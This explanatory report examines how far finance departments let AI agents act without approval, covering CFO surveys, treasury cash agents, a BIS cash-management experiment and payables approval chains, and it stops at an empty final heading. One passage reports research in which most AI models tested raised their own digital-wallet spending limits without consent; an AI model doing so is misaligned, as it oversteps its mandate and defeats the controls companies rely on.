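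Deloitte asked about confidence in AI governance, which is an even less direct measure of what CFOs allow AI to do. A CFO whose company barely uses AI could be fully confident in its governance, while one whose company has given agents a lot of authority may be nervous because of it. Many of the CFOs were also rating governance that someone else was mainly responsible for, since only 19% said they had the greatest responsibility for it at their company. Their most common internal concern was unpredictable or opaque cost (46%), and 25% were concerned about AI mistakes.

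### How 67% becomes 97%

Maximor announced that 97% of CFOs call human oversight critical, while the Journal of Accountancy reported two-thirds from the same survey. Both figures are correct. Maximor counted the 67% who called oversight "extremely" or "very" critical and the 30% who called it "somewhat" critical. The Journal of Accountancy counted only the 67%. The other 3% called oversight not too critical or not critical at all.

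"Somewhat critical" is an odd answer, because "critical" normally means indispensable. A CFO who chose it might be content to have staff check a few entries a month, but the 97% includes that CFO along with those who want someone to review everything. The question was also narrower than the headline. CFO Dive, a trade news site, describes it as being about oversight "for ensuring data accuracy in accounting", which is a separate issue from who should release a payment.

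On trust, Maximor announced only the strongest answer, the 14% of CFOs who completely trusted AI's accounting data. Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* reports the full results, in which another 41% mostly trusted it, 33% somewhat, 12% slightly and none "not at all". For oversight, Maximor added the top three answers together to get 97%. Doing the same for trust gives 88%. Counting only the top two answers gives 67% for oversight and 55% for trust, a much smaller gap than the one between 97% and 14%.

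Deloitte reported the two main answers from the 200 CFOs it surveyed separately. Adding them gives 96.5% with at least some confidence in their AI governance, but 57% of the same CFOs were less than confident.

### What the sponsors gain

Software companies can profit whether finance leaders want autonomous AI or fear it, because they can sell either agents or controls. Maximor concludes that CFOs want "intelligent escalation", meaning AI that handles routine transactions and passes uncertain ones to a person. It describes its own product the same way. OvationCXM sells banks a "control layer" for customers' agents, and its survey asked finance leaders whether they would let AI act with controls and whether they would pay their bank for the connection. Kyriba found a trust gap and sells what it calls trusted agentic AI. Deloitte may also win consulting work from CFOs who are unsure of their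 governance.

This doesn't make the answers false. Outside firms did the fieldwork for Maximor, Kyriba and OvationCXM, and Kyriba published enough detail for a careful reader to see that its 76% isn't about AI. Salesforce (2025), another software company, polled 261 CFOs with Morning Consult in a "double-blind" survey. This normally means that respondents don't know who is paying and the sponsor doesn't know who they are, so respondents aren't tempted to please the sponsor. But the sponsor can still choose the questions and which answers to put in the headline, and most of the discrepancies here come from those two choices.

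Some findings recur even though the surveys' sponsors sell different products. Finance leaders adopt AI despite their doubts. In Maximor's survey 88% used at least one agentic tool, in Kyriba's first survey 86% used AI in some or most financial decision-making, and 93% of Deloitte's CFOs said their organisations used it at least modestly across several key functions. Fewer than half of respondents were fully confident about accuracy (14%), security and compliance (46%) or governance (43%).

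Data security is another consistent concern. It was the most common worry about using AI in Kyriba's first survey, at 41%. It was also the top barrier to adopting AI in finance, at 47%, in Deloitte's Finance Trends 2026 survey of 1,326 finance leaders worldwide. The two figures are fairly similar even though the sponsors and questions differed, and both are well below the 76% in Kyriba's headline.

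None of these sponsors reports that most finance leaders would let AI move money without conditions. It is still unknown how many would let it send a payment within stated limits without a person's approval, because the PYMNTS question combines too many things and the OvationCXM question doesn't specify the controls.

### Surveys by professional bodies and a university

Professional bodies and universities have less to gain from either answer, but their most relevant surveys cover other questions. The European Association of Corporate Treasurers (EACT) received 283 responses from treasurers at European multinationals for its 2026 survey. *Treasury Compass 2026* (2026), a guide from Luxembourg's association of treasurers (ATEL), reports that 75 of them (about 27%) already used AI in some form and 57% intended to deploy it within 12 months. It also reports that 87% were interested in adopting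 AI, but its summary overstates this interest by labeling it "AI adoption intent". A treasurer who intends to deploy AI may want it only for cash forecasts, which would leave every payment decision with a person.

The Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports that 17% of organisations use AI to combat payments fraud. Truist, a bank, underwrote the survey. Low use could reflect cost or a lack of suitable tools as easily as a refusal to let AI block a payment.

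The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) has the strongest institutional backing, with the University of Cambridge behind it and contributors from the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. But the report studies financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. A bank's view of its own AI is weak evidence of whether a manufacturer's treasurer would let an AI agent send payment instructions to that bank.

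## How much do finance departments let AI do without approval today?

Finance departments report that AI runs an average of 11% of their core workflows autonomously "with minimal human input" and supports 63% for "simple or pre-configured tasks". Respondents expected the autonomous share to reach 16% within a year. These figures come from a Forrester Consulting survey of 1,279 people with a say in their company's finance operations, conducted in February and March 2026. Airwallex, which sells payment and finance software, paid for the survey.

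A workflow here is a whole process, such as procure-to-pay, which runs from ordering goods to paying for them. The 11% is therefore not a share of transactions or money. "Minimal" input could include clicking "approve", in which case some of these workflows belong at the "act with approval" level. But the 63% may include some autonomous work, because companies often configure a task in advance so that nobody has to approve it each time.

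A finance director at a British travel technology company told Forrester that the company's bots read emails from business partners, identify each request, fetch the documents from the accounting system and reply. Staff review the output and do a final check. This example is hard to classify because it is unclear whether staff check the replies before they go out, which would mean the bots act with approval, or afterwards, which would leave staff only on the loop.

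Every company in the sample at least planned to adopt AI within 12 months, and 84% had already adopted it in some workflows. Companies with no interest in AI are missing, so the autonomous share across all companies is presumably below 11%. All but 3% of respondents reported annual revenue of at least $1 billion, yet none reported more than 1,000 employees. That implies revenue of at least $1 million per employee at nearly every company, which is unusually high, so some respondents may have given the head count of a division.

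Forrester says 19% of finance teams in North America report autonomous AI, against 15% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 16% in Asia-Pacific. All three figures are above the 11% average, which would be impossible if they measured the same thing. Weighted by each region's share of the sample, they average 16%, so they are probably expectations for next year. The industry figures are consistent with the 11% average. They range from 15% to 19% in financial services, technology and professional services, and from 5% to 9% in travel, advertising, retail and media.

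KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026) reports a far higher figure because it counts companies instead of workflows. The accounting and consulting firm surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in March 2026, at companies with revenue of at least $250 million ($500 million in the US). Seventy-one percent were at least deploying agentic AI in finance, and 53% had gone further by scaling it up, coordinating agents or building multi-agent systems.

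A company with 20 finance workflows and an agent running two of them would be included in KPMG's 71% but would count as only 10% in Forrester's average. KPMG also defined agentic AI as systems that work "autonomously or semi-autonomously", so its 71% may include companies where a person approves everything an agent does.

### Planning, treasury and payables

The strongest claims of AI use are in financial planning. Vena, which sells planning software, polled 431 finance professionals in October 2025 for *The 2026 FP&A Impact Report* (2026), and 387 of them answered a question about AI agents in planning work. Of those, 34% said they had fully integrated agents across planning, and another 16% had done so both in planning and in other parts of the business. Agents were used in selected workflows by 22%, while 15% were trying out one or two uses and 14% had none.

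"Fully integrated" describes how widely a company uses agents, but it is weak evidence of how much authority they have. An agent could draft every forecast in the company and still have no power to change a budget. Forecasts don't move money until someone acts on them, so most of this work is probably at the "assist" or "recommend" level. Vena asked only about agents' future authority, and 37% of 335 respondents expected agents to "fully operate" more than half of planning workflows within 24 months, with people overseeing only high-stakes exceptions.

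There is also reason to doubt that half of these companies have fully integrated agents. Only 42% of Vena's respondents had full, real-time connections between their planning tools and the systems that hold their data. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% said they had "fully integrated" agents into planning tools that were not fully connected to their company's data.

Bain's *CFOs funded AI revolution now they are joining it*, based on the firm's 2026 survey of 102 CFOs, puts full-scale use of machine learning in planning forecasts at roughly 12%, although machine learning is older and simpler to adopt than an agent. The 95% interval for Bain's figure runs from about 6% to 20%, far below Vena's 50%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Chatterjee (2026), writing for the planning-software company OneStream about another survey of planning teams, calls their adoption of agentic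 AI "still mostly aspirational".

Treasury departments report using AI much less. Crisil Coalition Greenwich, a research firm that follows corporate banking, surveyed over 100 treasurers at companies with turnover above $500 million in June 2025 and announced the results in February 2026. *AI in corporate treasury* (Crisil Coalition Greenwich, 2026) reports that about half of the companies had not deployed AI in treasury at all, and fewer than one in ten had built it into daily work such as forecasting and fraud detection. None of the surveyed companies in the US or Europe had made it part of treasury strategy and decision-making.

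Crisil Coalition Greenwich ran a separate survey of 142 large companies in early 2026. More than half of their treasuries were using AI to reconcile accounts or expected to within 12 months. Almost half said the same about cash-flow forecasting and liquidity planning, and more than a third about managing payments and exceptions. Each figure combines companies that use AI with companies that expect to, so the results don't show how far treasuries have moved since 2025. Miarka (2026), who runs the firm's corporate banking research, argues in *Tech in corporate treasury* that companies are now ramping up AI in key treasury functions, and may have seen a breakdown that supports this. In the survey, "managing payments" could mean flagging a suspicious payment or releasing a good one, which need very different levels of authority.

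Accounts payable, the team that handles suppliers' invoices, has more AI in daily use. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (2026), from Basware, which sells invoice software, presents another Forrester survey of 231 people responsible for finance or payables technology in the UK, US, France and Germany, conducted in March 2026. Sixty-seven percent used AI for targeted payables tasks. According to Basware's *From Experimentation to Execution*, respondents thought AI would most benefit invoice data capture (43%), invoice matching (30%) and fraud detection (28%). AI can do all three without permission to make payments.

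Basware also announced that only 39% had "built the operating model to execute at scale", and wrote in its headline that most finance leaders aren't ready to control AI. The 39% is the share that run an AI centre of excellence, usually a central team that sets standards and helps other teams adopt the technology. A company's approval rules for payments can be strict or lax whether or not it has such a team. More than 60% of the same respondents said they had clear AI guidelines and risk frameworks, which seems to conflict with the headline.

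The table sorts these results by function. The last column is inferred from the tasks each source describes, because none of the sponsors used the four levels of authority.

| Function | What respondents reported | Likely level of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% had fully integrated agents (Vena); about 12% used machine learning in forecasts at full scale (Bain) | Assist or recommend |
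| Treasury | Fewer than 10% used AI in daily workflows in June 2025 (Crisil Coalition Greenwich) | Assist or recommend for forecasts; unclear for fraud detection, where AI could flag a payment or block it |
| Accounts payable | 67% used AI for targeted tasks (Basware) | Mostly assist |
| All finance work, by company | 71% were at least deploying agentic AI (KPMG) | Any level at which an agent acts, with or without approval |
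| All finance work, by workflow | 63% had AI support for simple or pre-configured tasks (Forrester) | Assist, or act within fixed rules |
| All finance work, by workflow | 11% ran autonomously with minimal human input (Forrester) | Act autonomously, perhaps with some approvals |

Forrester found some of the highest levels of AI execution in transaction-heavy processes, such as procure-to-pay and collecting money from customers, and slower progress towards autonomy in audits, controls and reporting. This is almost the reverse of what CFOs told PYMNTS in October 2025, when more said they would accept advice on cash than would automate routine work such as reconciling accounts. In practice, companies may give software more authority over repetitive work because the steps and thresholds already exist.

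### Why adoption rates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from who answered the surveys. Technology and financial services companies make up 58% of KPMG's sample, and KPMG warns that its headline adoption figures partly reflect this. KPMG's best-known comparison shows active AI use in finance rising from 30% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, but the scope of the question changed between the two surveys, and KPMG calls the results only "directionally comparable". Adoption has very probably risen, but these figures are not comparable enough to calculate a growth rate.

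Ownership and size may also affect adoption. In Consero's *AI Deployment in Finance Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2026), 42% of 102 finance leaders had AI broadly or fully embedded in finance, up from 22% a year earlier. They all worked for investor-backed businesses with revenue of $20 million to $500 million, the kind of business Consero sells outsourced finance work to. A business of that size has fewer old systems to connect than a multinational. But Consero asked about finance as a whole and Crisil Coalition Greenwich asked about treasury, so the difference between 42% and "fewer than one in ten" reflects both the kinds of companies surveyed and the function they were asked about.

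Other adoption figures are higher because they include pilots. Vena says that 86% of finance teams actively use AI, up from almost 57% in its previous report. That 86% matches the share who gave any answer other than "not at all" when asked about agents in planning, including the 15% who were only trying out one or two uses. Similarly, the research firm Gartner found that close to 60% of finance teams were either piloting AI or had fully implemented it, while only 7% of CFOs reported a strong impact, according to Journal of Accountancy's *How are finance teams really using AI and automation* (2026).

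The hardest problem is deciding what counts as AI. Finance departments have long used software that follows fixed rules, for example to schedule a payment when the invoice, purchase order and delivery note agree. This software doesn't use a trained model, but a respondent could still call it AI, particularly if the vendor does. Crisil Coalition Greenwich counted treasuries as having deployed AI even though it described their progress as often "relatively basic process automation".

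Ottimate, which sells payables software, found that 93% of organisations had automated some of their payables work. Only 4% had automated the whole process from invoice to payment, according to Chain Store Age's *Survey: Only 4% of finance teams fully automate accounts payable*, and most still relied on manual steps for data entry, approvals and exceptions. In the *AI Momentum Report* from Vic.ai, which also sells payables software, 72% of nearly 800 respondents already used "some form of AI" in finance or payables. That wording is broad enough to cover many of the organisations in Ottimate's 93%.

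A manufacturer might read invoices with AI, pay matched invoices by a fixed rule and be testing a planning agent. Vic.ai, Basware and Vena would count it as an AI user, but Bain's survey would not count it among the companies with full-scale machine learning. If its finance manager thought of the payment rule as AI, the rule would also count as an autonomous workflow in Forrester's average, even though it may have been running unattended for 15 years.

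### Banks and other regulated firms

In the UK, financial firms have adopted AI agents widely but give them little authority. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate these firms, published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI and 80% were deploying agents. Most of these agents recommended actions, and people made the decisions and carried them out. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

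The base for the agent percentages is smaller than 196. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says its detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, unless the regulators state otherwise. On that base, 80% is 84 firms and 2% is two firms, and the 95% interval for the 2% figure runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Fewer than 10% of firms, or at most ten, expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The results describe the firms that took part, and the ten largest users accounted for 43% of all AI systems reported.

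The previous edition, in 2024, classed each use of AI by how far it automated decisions. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but this doesn't show that nothing has changed, because the 2024 figure is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. A firm with 50 uses of AI, one of them fully autonomous, would have matched the 2024 average, and it might or might not describe that one as having "broad autonomy".

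Much depends on what "broad" means. CIO Dive, a trade news site, cites a June report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all financial services firms, compared with the UK regulators' 2%. An agent that can search a database without approval is autonomous in one sense, but it has far less authority than an agent that can send a payment.

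Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, with varying degrees of autonomy. (The published percentages are all multiples of five, so they probably refer to the 20 groups, which would mean six users and five pilots.) The regulator wants controls in proportion to an agent's permissions and potential impact. It says it does not intend to require human approval of every output or action, so any firm there that has a person approve every payment does so by choice or because of another rule.

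Banks are only a rough guide to what a manufacturer's finance department does. A bank's AI agent may handle customers' money under rules that protect those customers, while a manufacturer's agent pays the company's own bills. Manufacturers also usually have no regulator asking about their AI, as banks do. Some ordinary companies may well give agents more authority over payments than banks do because nobody outside the company has asked them to justify it.

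### What approval logs would show

All of these figures are self-reported. None of the surveys examined approval logs, which record who approved which action and when, so they don't give override rates (the share of an AI system's proposals that a person changes or rejects). KPMG found that 33% of organisations were increasing human-in-the-loop oversight in response to concerns about AI, but didn't report how often the people involved reject a proposal.

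Some companies could probably use records they already hold to work out how often people override their AI. In KPMG's survey, 42% strongly agreed that they could produce audit evidence about their AI efficiently and without disruption. But only 29% formally tracked where AI adoption fails, which is the kind of tracking that would include an override rate.

A log would also show what "autonomous" means in a given department. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices in a month. Its AI agent pays 700 small ones, averaging $400, without approval. It sends the other 300, averaging $20,000, to staff, who change or reject 12. The agent has paid 70% of the invoices on its own, but these make up less than 5% of the total amount invoiced. Staff have overridden 4% of the proposals they reviewed. A finance manager could accurately describe this workflow in a survey as either autonomous or under human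 control.

The 4% could mean the agent was right about the other 288 invoices, or that staff approved some bad ones. To find out which, the company would have to recheck a sample of those 288, and it would learn more by also checking some of the 700 that nobody looked at.

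## How is approval arranged when AI manages cash?

Companies that let an AI agent move cash typically allow it to make small, low-risk transfers on its own and require a person to approve larger ones. Few companies use such agents. According to PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026), the share of finance teams that use generative AI to manage cash flow rose from 16% to 80% in a year. Only 5% use agentic AI for it, compared with 6% in 2025.

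These figures may come from PYMNTS's October 2026 *Time to Cash* survey of 100 US CFOs. If so, the 5% is five CFOs, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, and the drop from 6% is far too small to show a real change. The Agentic Edge Index's 89% counts companies that use agents for any purpose, and most of them probably don't use agents to manage cash. Even the 5% may overstate how many companies let an agent transfer money, because managing cash flow also includes tasks like chasing customers for unpaid invoices.

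AI that only informs people is far more common. PYMNTS's *Study Finds CFOs Find AI Can't Clear Every Cash Flow Bottleneck* reports that 94% of the companies in the *Time to Cash* survey use at least one AI tool for cash flow, up from 70% in 2025. It also reports that 80% of the CFOs shortened their cash conversion cycle, the time between paying suppliers and collecting from customers, by a net 3.7 days. That would free roughly $10m at a company with $1bn in annual sales. PYMNTS links the gain to AI and faster forecasts, but only six of the 100 companies used no AI, too few for a useful comparison.

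In the article on autonomous cash management, 28% of respondents said AI-generated insights had the greatest impact on their cash flow decisions, nearly as many as the 29% who chose dashboards of business data. People still make these decisions, but AI can influence them considerably without being authorized to move money.

### How a treasury agent works

PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash* describes a short cycle that a treasury agent repeats. The agent reads the balances of the company's operating, central and subsidiary accounts in near real time. It forecasts cash coming in and going out, then compares the result with the company's cash policy to calculate any surplus or shortfall. It moves surplus cash into a money market fund (a pooled investment in very short-term debt), an overnight deposit or an internal pool, and brings it back when the company needs it for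 payroll, supplier invoices or an unexpected bill.

The agent's level of authority affects only who makes the transfer and whether anyone approves it first. At every level, the transfer depends on the balance and the forecast. If a subsidiary forgets to enter a tax payment, the agent will propose moving too much cash, even if it applies the policy correctly.

Companies set two kinds of limit on the agent. A minimum balance, a list of permitted investments and a cap on the amount held with any one bank or fund are meant to block any transfer that would breach them. An approval threshold lets a transfer above it go ahead if a person agrees. PYMNTS says companies typically restrict agents to low-risk, short-term investments and send larger transfers to a person.

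Spending limits don't constrain an AI agent that can change them. According to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the AI models they tested could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without a person's consent. Deutsche Bank and Ant Digital Technologies (2026), which both have a commercial interest in such agents, recommend separating the AI that proposes a transfer from the rule-based software that checks it and from the system that executes it.

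Companies also test agents before relying on them. The agent makes proposals each day while staff manage the cash as usual, and someone compares the two. This is a sensible precaution, but an agent that gets nearly one day in twenty wrong could still go 60 working days without a bad proposal. A test during a quiet quarter also gives little evidence of how the agent would behave when a large customer fails to pay.

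Once the agent is live, its log should record each action with the inputs and policy behind it. Reviewers can see from the log afterwards that the agent used an old balance, but logging won't stop the transfer.

### An account with $18m

Suppose an account holds $18m, the policy requires at least $10m to stay there, and $3m is due out today. The company can move

$18m − $10m − $3m = $5m.

The treasurer lets the agent move up to $2m alone and requires it to ask above that.

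If the $2m limit applies to each transfer, it hardly limits the total an agent can move. An agent that checks the account every hour and finds $5m spare at nine o'clock would move $2m then, another $2m at ten and the last $1m at eleven. It would have moved all $5m without human approval, and without breaking the rule or trying to evade it.

This gets worse if the forecast omits the $3m payment. The agent then calculates that $8m is spare and makes four $2m transfers. The balance falls to $10m, and then to $7m when the payment goes out. With a cumulative limit of $2m a day, the same mistake would leave $13m in the account, still comfortably above the minimum.

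The cumulative limit has to cover every agent and account that draws on the same cash, or two agents could move $2m each. The limit resets each morning, so an agent could move $10m in a working week unless the company also caps the total that the agent has moved out and not yet returned. Transfers back into the account should have a separate limit. Otherwise, an agent that reaches its limit in the morning can't return the money for payroll in the afternoon.

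After the agent moves its $2m, the treasurer must decide about the remaining $3m. Moving all of it would leave a forecast balance of exactly $10m, with no room for error. The table assumes that the forecast is right on average, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1m, and the cash earns 5% a year elsewhere and nothing in the account.

| Treasurer approves | Forecast balance | Chance of ending below $10m | Extra interest per night |
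|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $13m | 0.1% | $0 |
| $1m | $12m | 2% | $137 |
| $2m | $11m | 16% | $274 |
| $3m | $10m | 50% | $411 |

On paper, all four choices comply with the policy, so a request reading "Move $3m, within policy" would be accurate. But it would leave out how wrong the forecast tends to be, which the treasurer most needs to know. The treasurer also needs to see when the bank last updated the balance, which payments the forecast includes, what the agent has already moved that day, where the $3m would go, how much the company already keeps there and how soon it could get the money back.

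If the $10m minimum is just a cushion, one night at $9.5m does little harm, but if a loan agreement requires it, that shortfall could put the company in default. $411 is too little to justify an even chance of that. The treasurer should be able to approve part of the $3m request, since an approver who can only accept or refuse all of it has to choose between the top and bottom rows.

If the treasurer doesn't reply before the bank's cut-off time, the company loses at most $411 in interest. Waiting is riskier when the transfer would return cash to an account that is about to run short. A company could reasonably let the agent return cash without approval but require approval to send it out.

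### A language model as cash manager

*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports the best-known experiment on AI as a cash manager. Aldasoro and Desai asked a language model to manage a bank's payments in a system where large banks settle with one another one payment at a time. A bank there has to put up collateral to get cash from the central bank, so holding plenty is expensive, but holding too little delays payments. A company treasurer faces a similar trade-off, with smaller sums and usually more time.

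Aldasoro and Desai described three simplified situations to o3, a model OpenAI has since replaced, and asked what it would do. They ran each prompt ten times.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available; two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment possible in the next period | Delay both payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available; payments of $1 and $2 waiting; 90% chance of receiving $2; 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
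| Choose how much cash to start with, at a cost of 1.5%; $5 to pay first, then a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment; 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of the two periods | Start with $5 | 8 of 10 |

Even if all ten runs give the same answer, the model might still answer differently up to 31% of the time. The larger problem is that Aldasoro and Desai mostly measured consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

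In the first situation, the model still delayed both payments in all ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. The paper interprets this as a clear precautionary motive. Whether the delay is prudent depends on costs that the prompt didn't give. Delaying both payments holds up $2 for certain, while sending them holds up $10 with probability p, so delaying is cheaper only if holding up an urgent dollar costs more than 0.2/p times as much as holding up an ordinary one. That ratio is 0.4 at a 50% chance, 40 at 0.5% and 200 at 0.1%. A company whose agent held back supplier payments for a one-in-200 chance of an emergency would pay late most of the time.

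Aldasoro and Desai call the second answer "not fully optimal", which understates the mistake. If the model sends $1, it has $9 left and can cover the urgent $10 only if the incoming $2 arrives. If it sends the $2 payment instead, it has $8 left and still needs only the incoming $2 to cover the urgent $10. Sending $2 therefore settles twice as much at no extra risk. The model explained that sending only the $1 would "preserve as much liquidity as possible", but sending nothing would have preserved more.

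The model also gave this answer when the chance of receiving the $2 was lowered to 10%. Sending $1 then creates a 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) of being unable to make the urgent payment. In the first situation, the same model chose not to send $2 when the equivalent risk was 0.5%. A treasurer with a consistent attitude to risk wouldn't reject the 0.5% risk and accept the 45% one.

In the third situation, the model correctly chose to start with $5 but miscalculated the risk. It put the probability of having to borrow at 0.00045. With $5, the bank is short if the urgent payment arises and either incoming payment fails to arrive, which has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.018, about 40 times the model's estimate. Starting with $5 is still the right choice because it costs 7.5 cents, plus about half a cent in expected penalties if later borrowing costs 3%, whereas starting with $10 costs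 15 cents. But someone who approved the plan because of the stated risk would have relied on a wrong number.

Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode, which can operate a web browser, complete a multiple-choice form about cash management. When a question described suspicious instructions, such as several $50m transfers from a client who usually sends $1m to $5m, the agent tended to ask for human intervention. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no error rate, and the answer options included verifying or flagging the instruction, a hint that the agent wouldn't get from a real queue of transfers.

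The paper concludes that the model "closely replicates key prudential cash-management practices". That conclusion rests on a comparison with textbook principles, since no human cash managers took the test. Aldasoro and Desai mainly tested advice that a person would carry out, the kind that 52% of CFOs told PYMNTS in October 2025 they would accept. Their five-level scale goes from a person carrying out the AI's proposals to software carrying out set routines by itself, with no level for software that acts after a person approves. The experiment is evidence that a general-purpose model could draft sensible advice on simple cash problems in 2025, but much weaker evidence that anyone should approve the advice without redoing the calculations.

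### When many agents move cash at once

The model gave the same answer in all ten runs of the first situation. If ten banks had used it, they would probably all have held back their payments. Aldasoro and Desai tested one agent at a time, but they list such synchronised behaviour among the risks of relying on similar systems.

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, raised the same concern in September 2026, warning in *Agentic Payments* that AI agents could behave as a herd and increase operational and systemic risks. It expects users to limit their agents with mandates, such as a cap on amounts. It says agents still account for only a small share of payments. According to Realtid's *Tysk centralbank*, a Swedish summary, the Bundesbank sees uses for agents at banks and larger companies, such as planning payments and managing liquidity. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make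 the Same Decision?* (2026) applies the warning to company treasuries, where agents could all at once move cash, hedge currencies or cut their exposure to the same bank.

Approval inside each company doesn't remove the risk of a bank run, because each treasurer can make the right decision for their own company and still contribute to one. Suppose 1,000 companies each have $5m to spare at the same bank, and a rating agency downgrades it. If each company's AI agent can move $2m a day without approval, $2bn leaves the bank. The agents then ask to move the other $3m, and each treasurer sees a weaker bank, a safe alternative and a transfer that complies with the policy. If they all approve, the bank loses $5bn in deposits. A reviewer at any one company would find no mistake, and a treasurer who suspects that the others are approving has even more reason to approve too.

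Agents can also cause problems by holding cash back. Suppose company A is waiting for money from B, B is waiting for money from C, and C is waiting for money from A. A cautious agent at each company could recommend delaying payment until the incoming money arrives. Each treasurer would see that a customer was late and might well approve the delay, and then none of the three companies would get paid.

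Approval does slow withdrawals, however. If some treasurers approve within ten minutes and others the next morning, the $3bn leaves over a day instead of all at once, which gives the bank and its regulators time to respond. But people can also withdraw money quickly. BTC-ECHO notes that mobile banking and social networks sped up withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

It is unclear how closely treasury agents would move together. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated AI investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*. Investors that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, all withdrew even when the fund was sound. Each default they experienced in training lowered the value they put on staying, while withdrawing always brought a small but certain return. Investors based on language models never withdrew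 from a sound fund, but they behaved unpredictably when the fund's condition was middling.

Many treasury agents use language models, so they may be less prone to herding than the Q-learning investors. The Bundesbank also worries that such agents are hard to predict and may not repeat the same decision. This makes them harder to audit, but it could also keep them from all moving at once. But the comparison with fund investors may not hold for bank accounts, and agents that disagree about an uncertain case could still agree about an obvious one, such as a bank that has just missed a payment.

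Any remedy for herding probably has to come from someone who can see more than one company. The Bank of England is studying the problem with the Bank for International Settlements and the Bundesbank, including whether authorities should introduce trading halts or emergency switches that would stop trading across a whole market, according to cash.ch's *KI-Agenten können laut Notenbankerin die Marktvolatilität in Stressphasen steigern*. BTC-ECHO reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, wants consent for each transaction an agent makes. That would slow a bank run, but depositors with a good reason to withdraw their money would still consent.

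## How is approval arranged when AI prepares or sends payments?

Payables software generally lets AI prepare a supplier payment and leaves a person to approve it. Corporate cards for AI agents, a newer product, let the software pay on its own within limits a person has set. In both cases, how well the approval works depends on the steps around it, such as who entered the supplier's bank details and who checks the bank statement afterwards.

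### From a new supplier to the bank statement

Before a company can pay the $240,000 invoice, it needs a record of the supplier, including a bank account. Creating this record is the step a fraudster most wants to influence, because every later payment goes to the account in it. Microsoft lists creating a supplier among the high-risk actions of Payables Agent, an AI agent for Business Central, one of its accounting programs. Microsoft designed the agent to ask a person to act when it can't find a supplier or ledger account that matches an invoice.

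Business Central's Payables Agent watches a mailbox, reads the PDF invoices that arrive and drafts the accounting entry. Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that it can now also do three-way matching, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. A person must approve each draft before the company posts it. Posting only records that the company owes the money, so approving the draft does not yet approve a payment.

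Ramp, which sells corporate cards and payables software, uses AI closer to the payment. Ramp says its software assigns bills to accounting codes, looks for duplicates and fraud, and checks bills against the company's policy. According to Ramp's *Bill Pay Fraud*, the fraud check applies to "eligible" drafts and bills, and a bill is eligible only if its payment method supports scanning.

Ramp's *Bill Pay approvals* lets a company list several approvers for one step and require approval from all of them, any one of them or a set number. If any one of them can approve, the quickest approver decides, and that person may be the least careful. Bramwell (2025), in *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*, reports that Ramp's software can process, approve and pay an invoice in as few as three clicks. If one person makes all three clicks, the company no longer has a separate maker and checker for that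 payment.

AI has also started approving some spending. According to Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics*, Ramp's agents can approve low-risk expenses automatically or give the approver a recommendation with reasons. The agents learn from staff behavior as well as written policy, so an agent at a company whose managers approve expensive dinners without scrutiny could learn to do the same. Ramp recommends a similar arrangement for invoices, with automatic approval for small, low-risk ones, because it says fixed approval chains "often turn into rubber-stamping".

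Irina Berkon, CFO of the blockchain company Metallicus, says in The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that permission to prepare or initiate a payment request shouldn't automatically include authority to approve and execute it. She would keep human approval, or several independent authorisations, for large or unusual payments.

The last step is reconciliation, in which staff compare the bank statement with the company's own records. Jake Shuster, CFO of the healthcare company Garner Health, told The Daily Upside that his team uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to produce its bank reconciliations. Garner has nearly 750 employees and four accountants. Reconciliation will catch a payment of the wrong amount, but it can easily miss a payment of the right amount to a forged account, because the bank statement and the ledger agree.

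| Step | What AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier set-up | Looks for the supplier in the company's records (Microsoft) | Acts when the agent finds no match (Microsoft) |
| Invoice and matching | Reads the invoice, compares it with the order and drafts the entry (Microsoft) | Approves the draft before posting (Microsoft) |
| Approval | Checks policy, duplicates and signs of fraud; can approve low-risk expenses (Ramp) | Approves the rest, under the rule the company chose (Ramp) |
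| Release | Prepares the payment request (Berkon) | Approves large or unusual payments (Berkon's recommendation) |
| Reconciliation | Produces the bank reconciliation (Garner Health) | Judges whether the result looks right (Garner Health) |

### One agent with every permission

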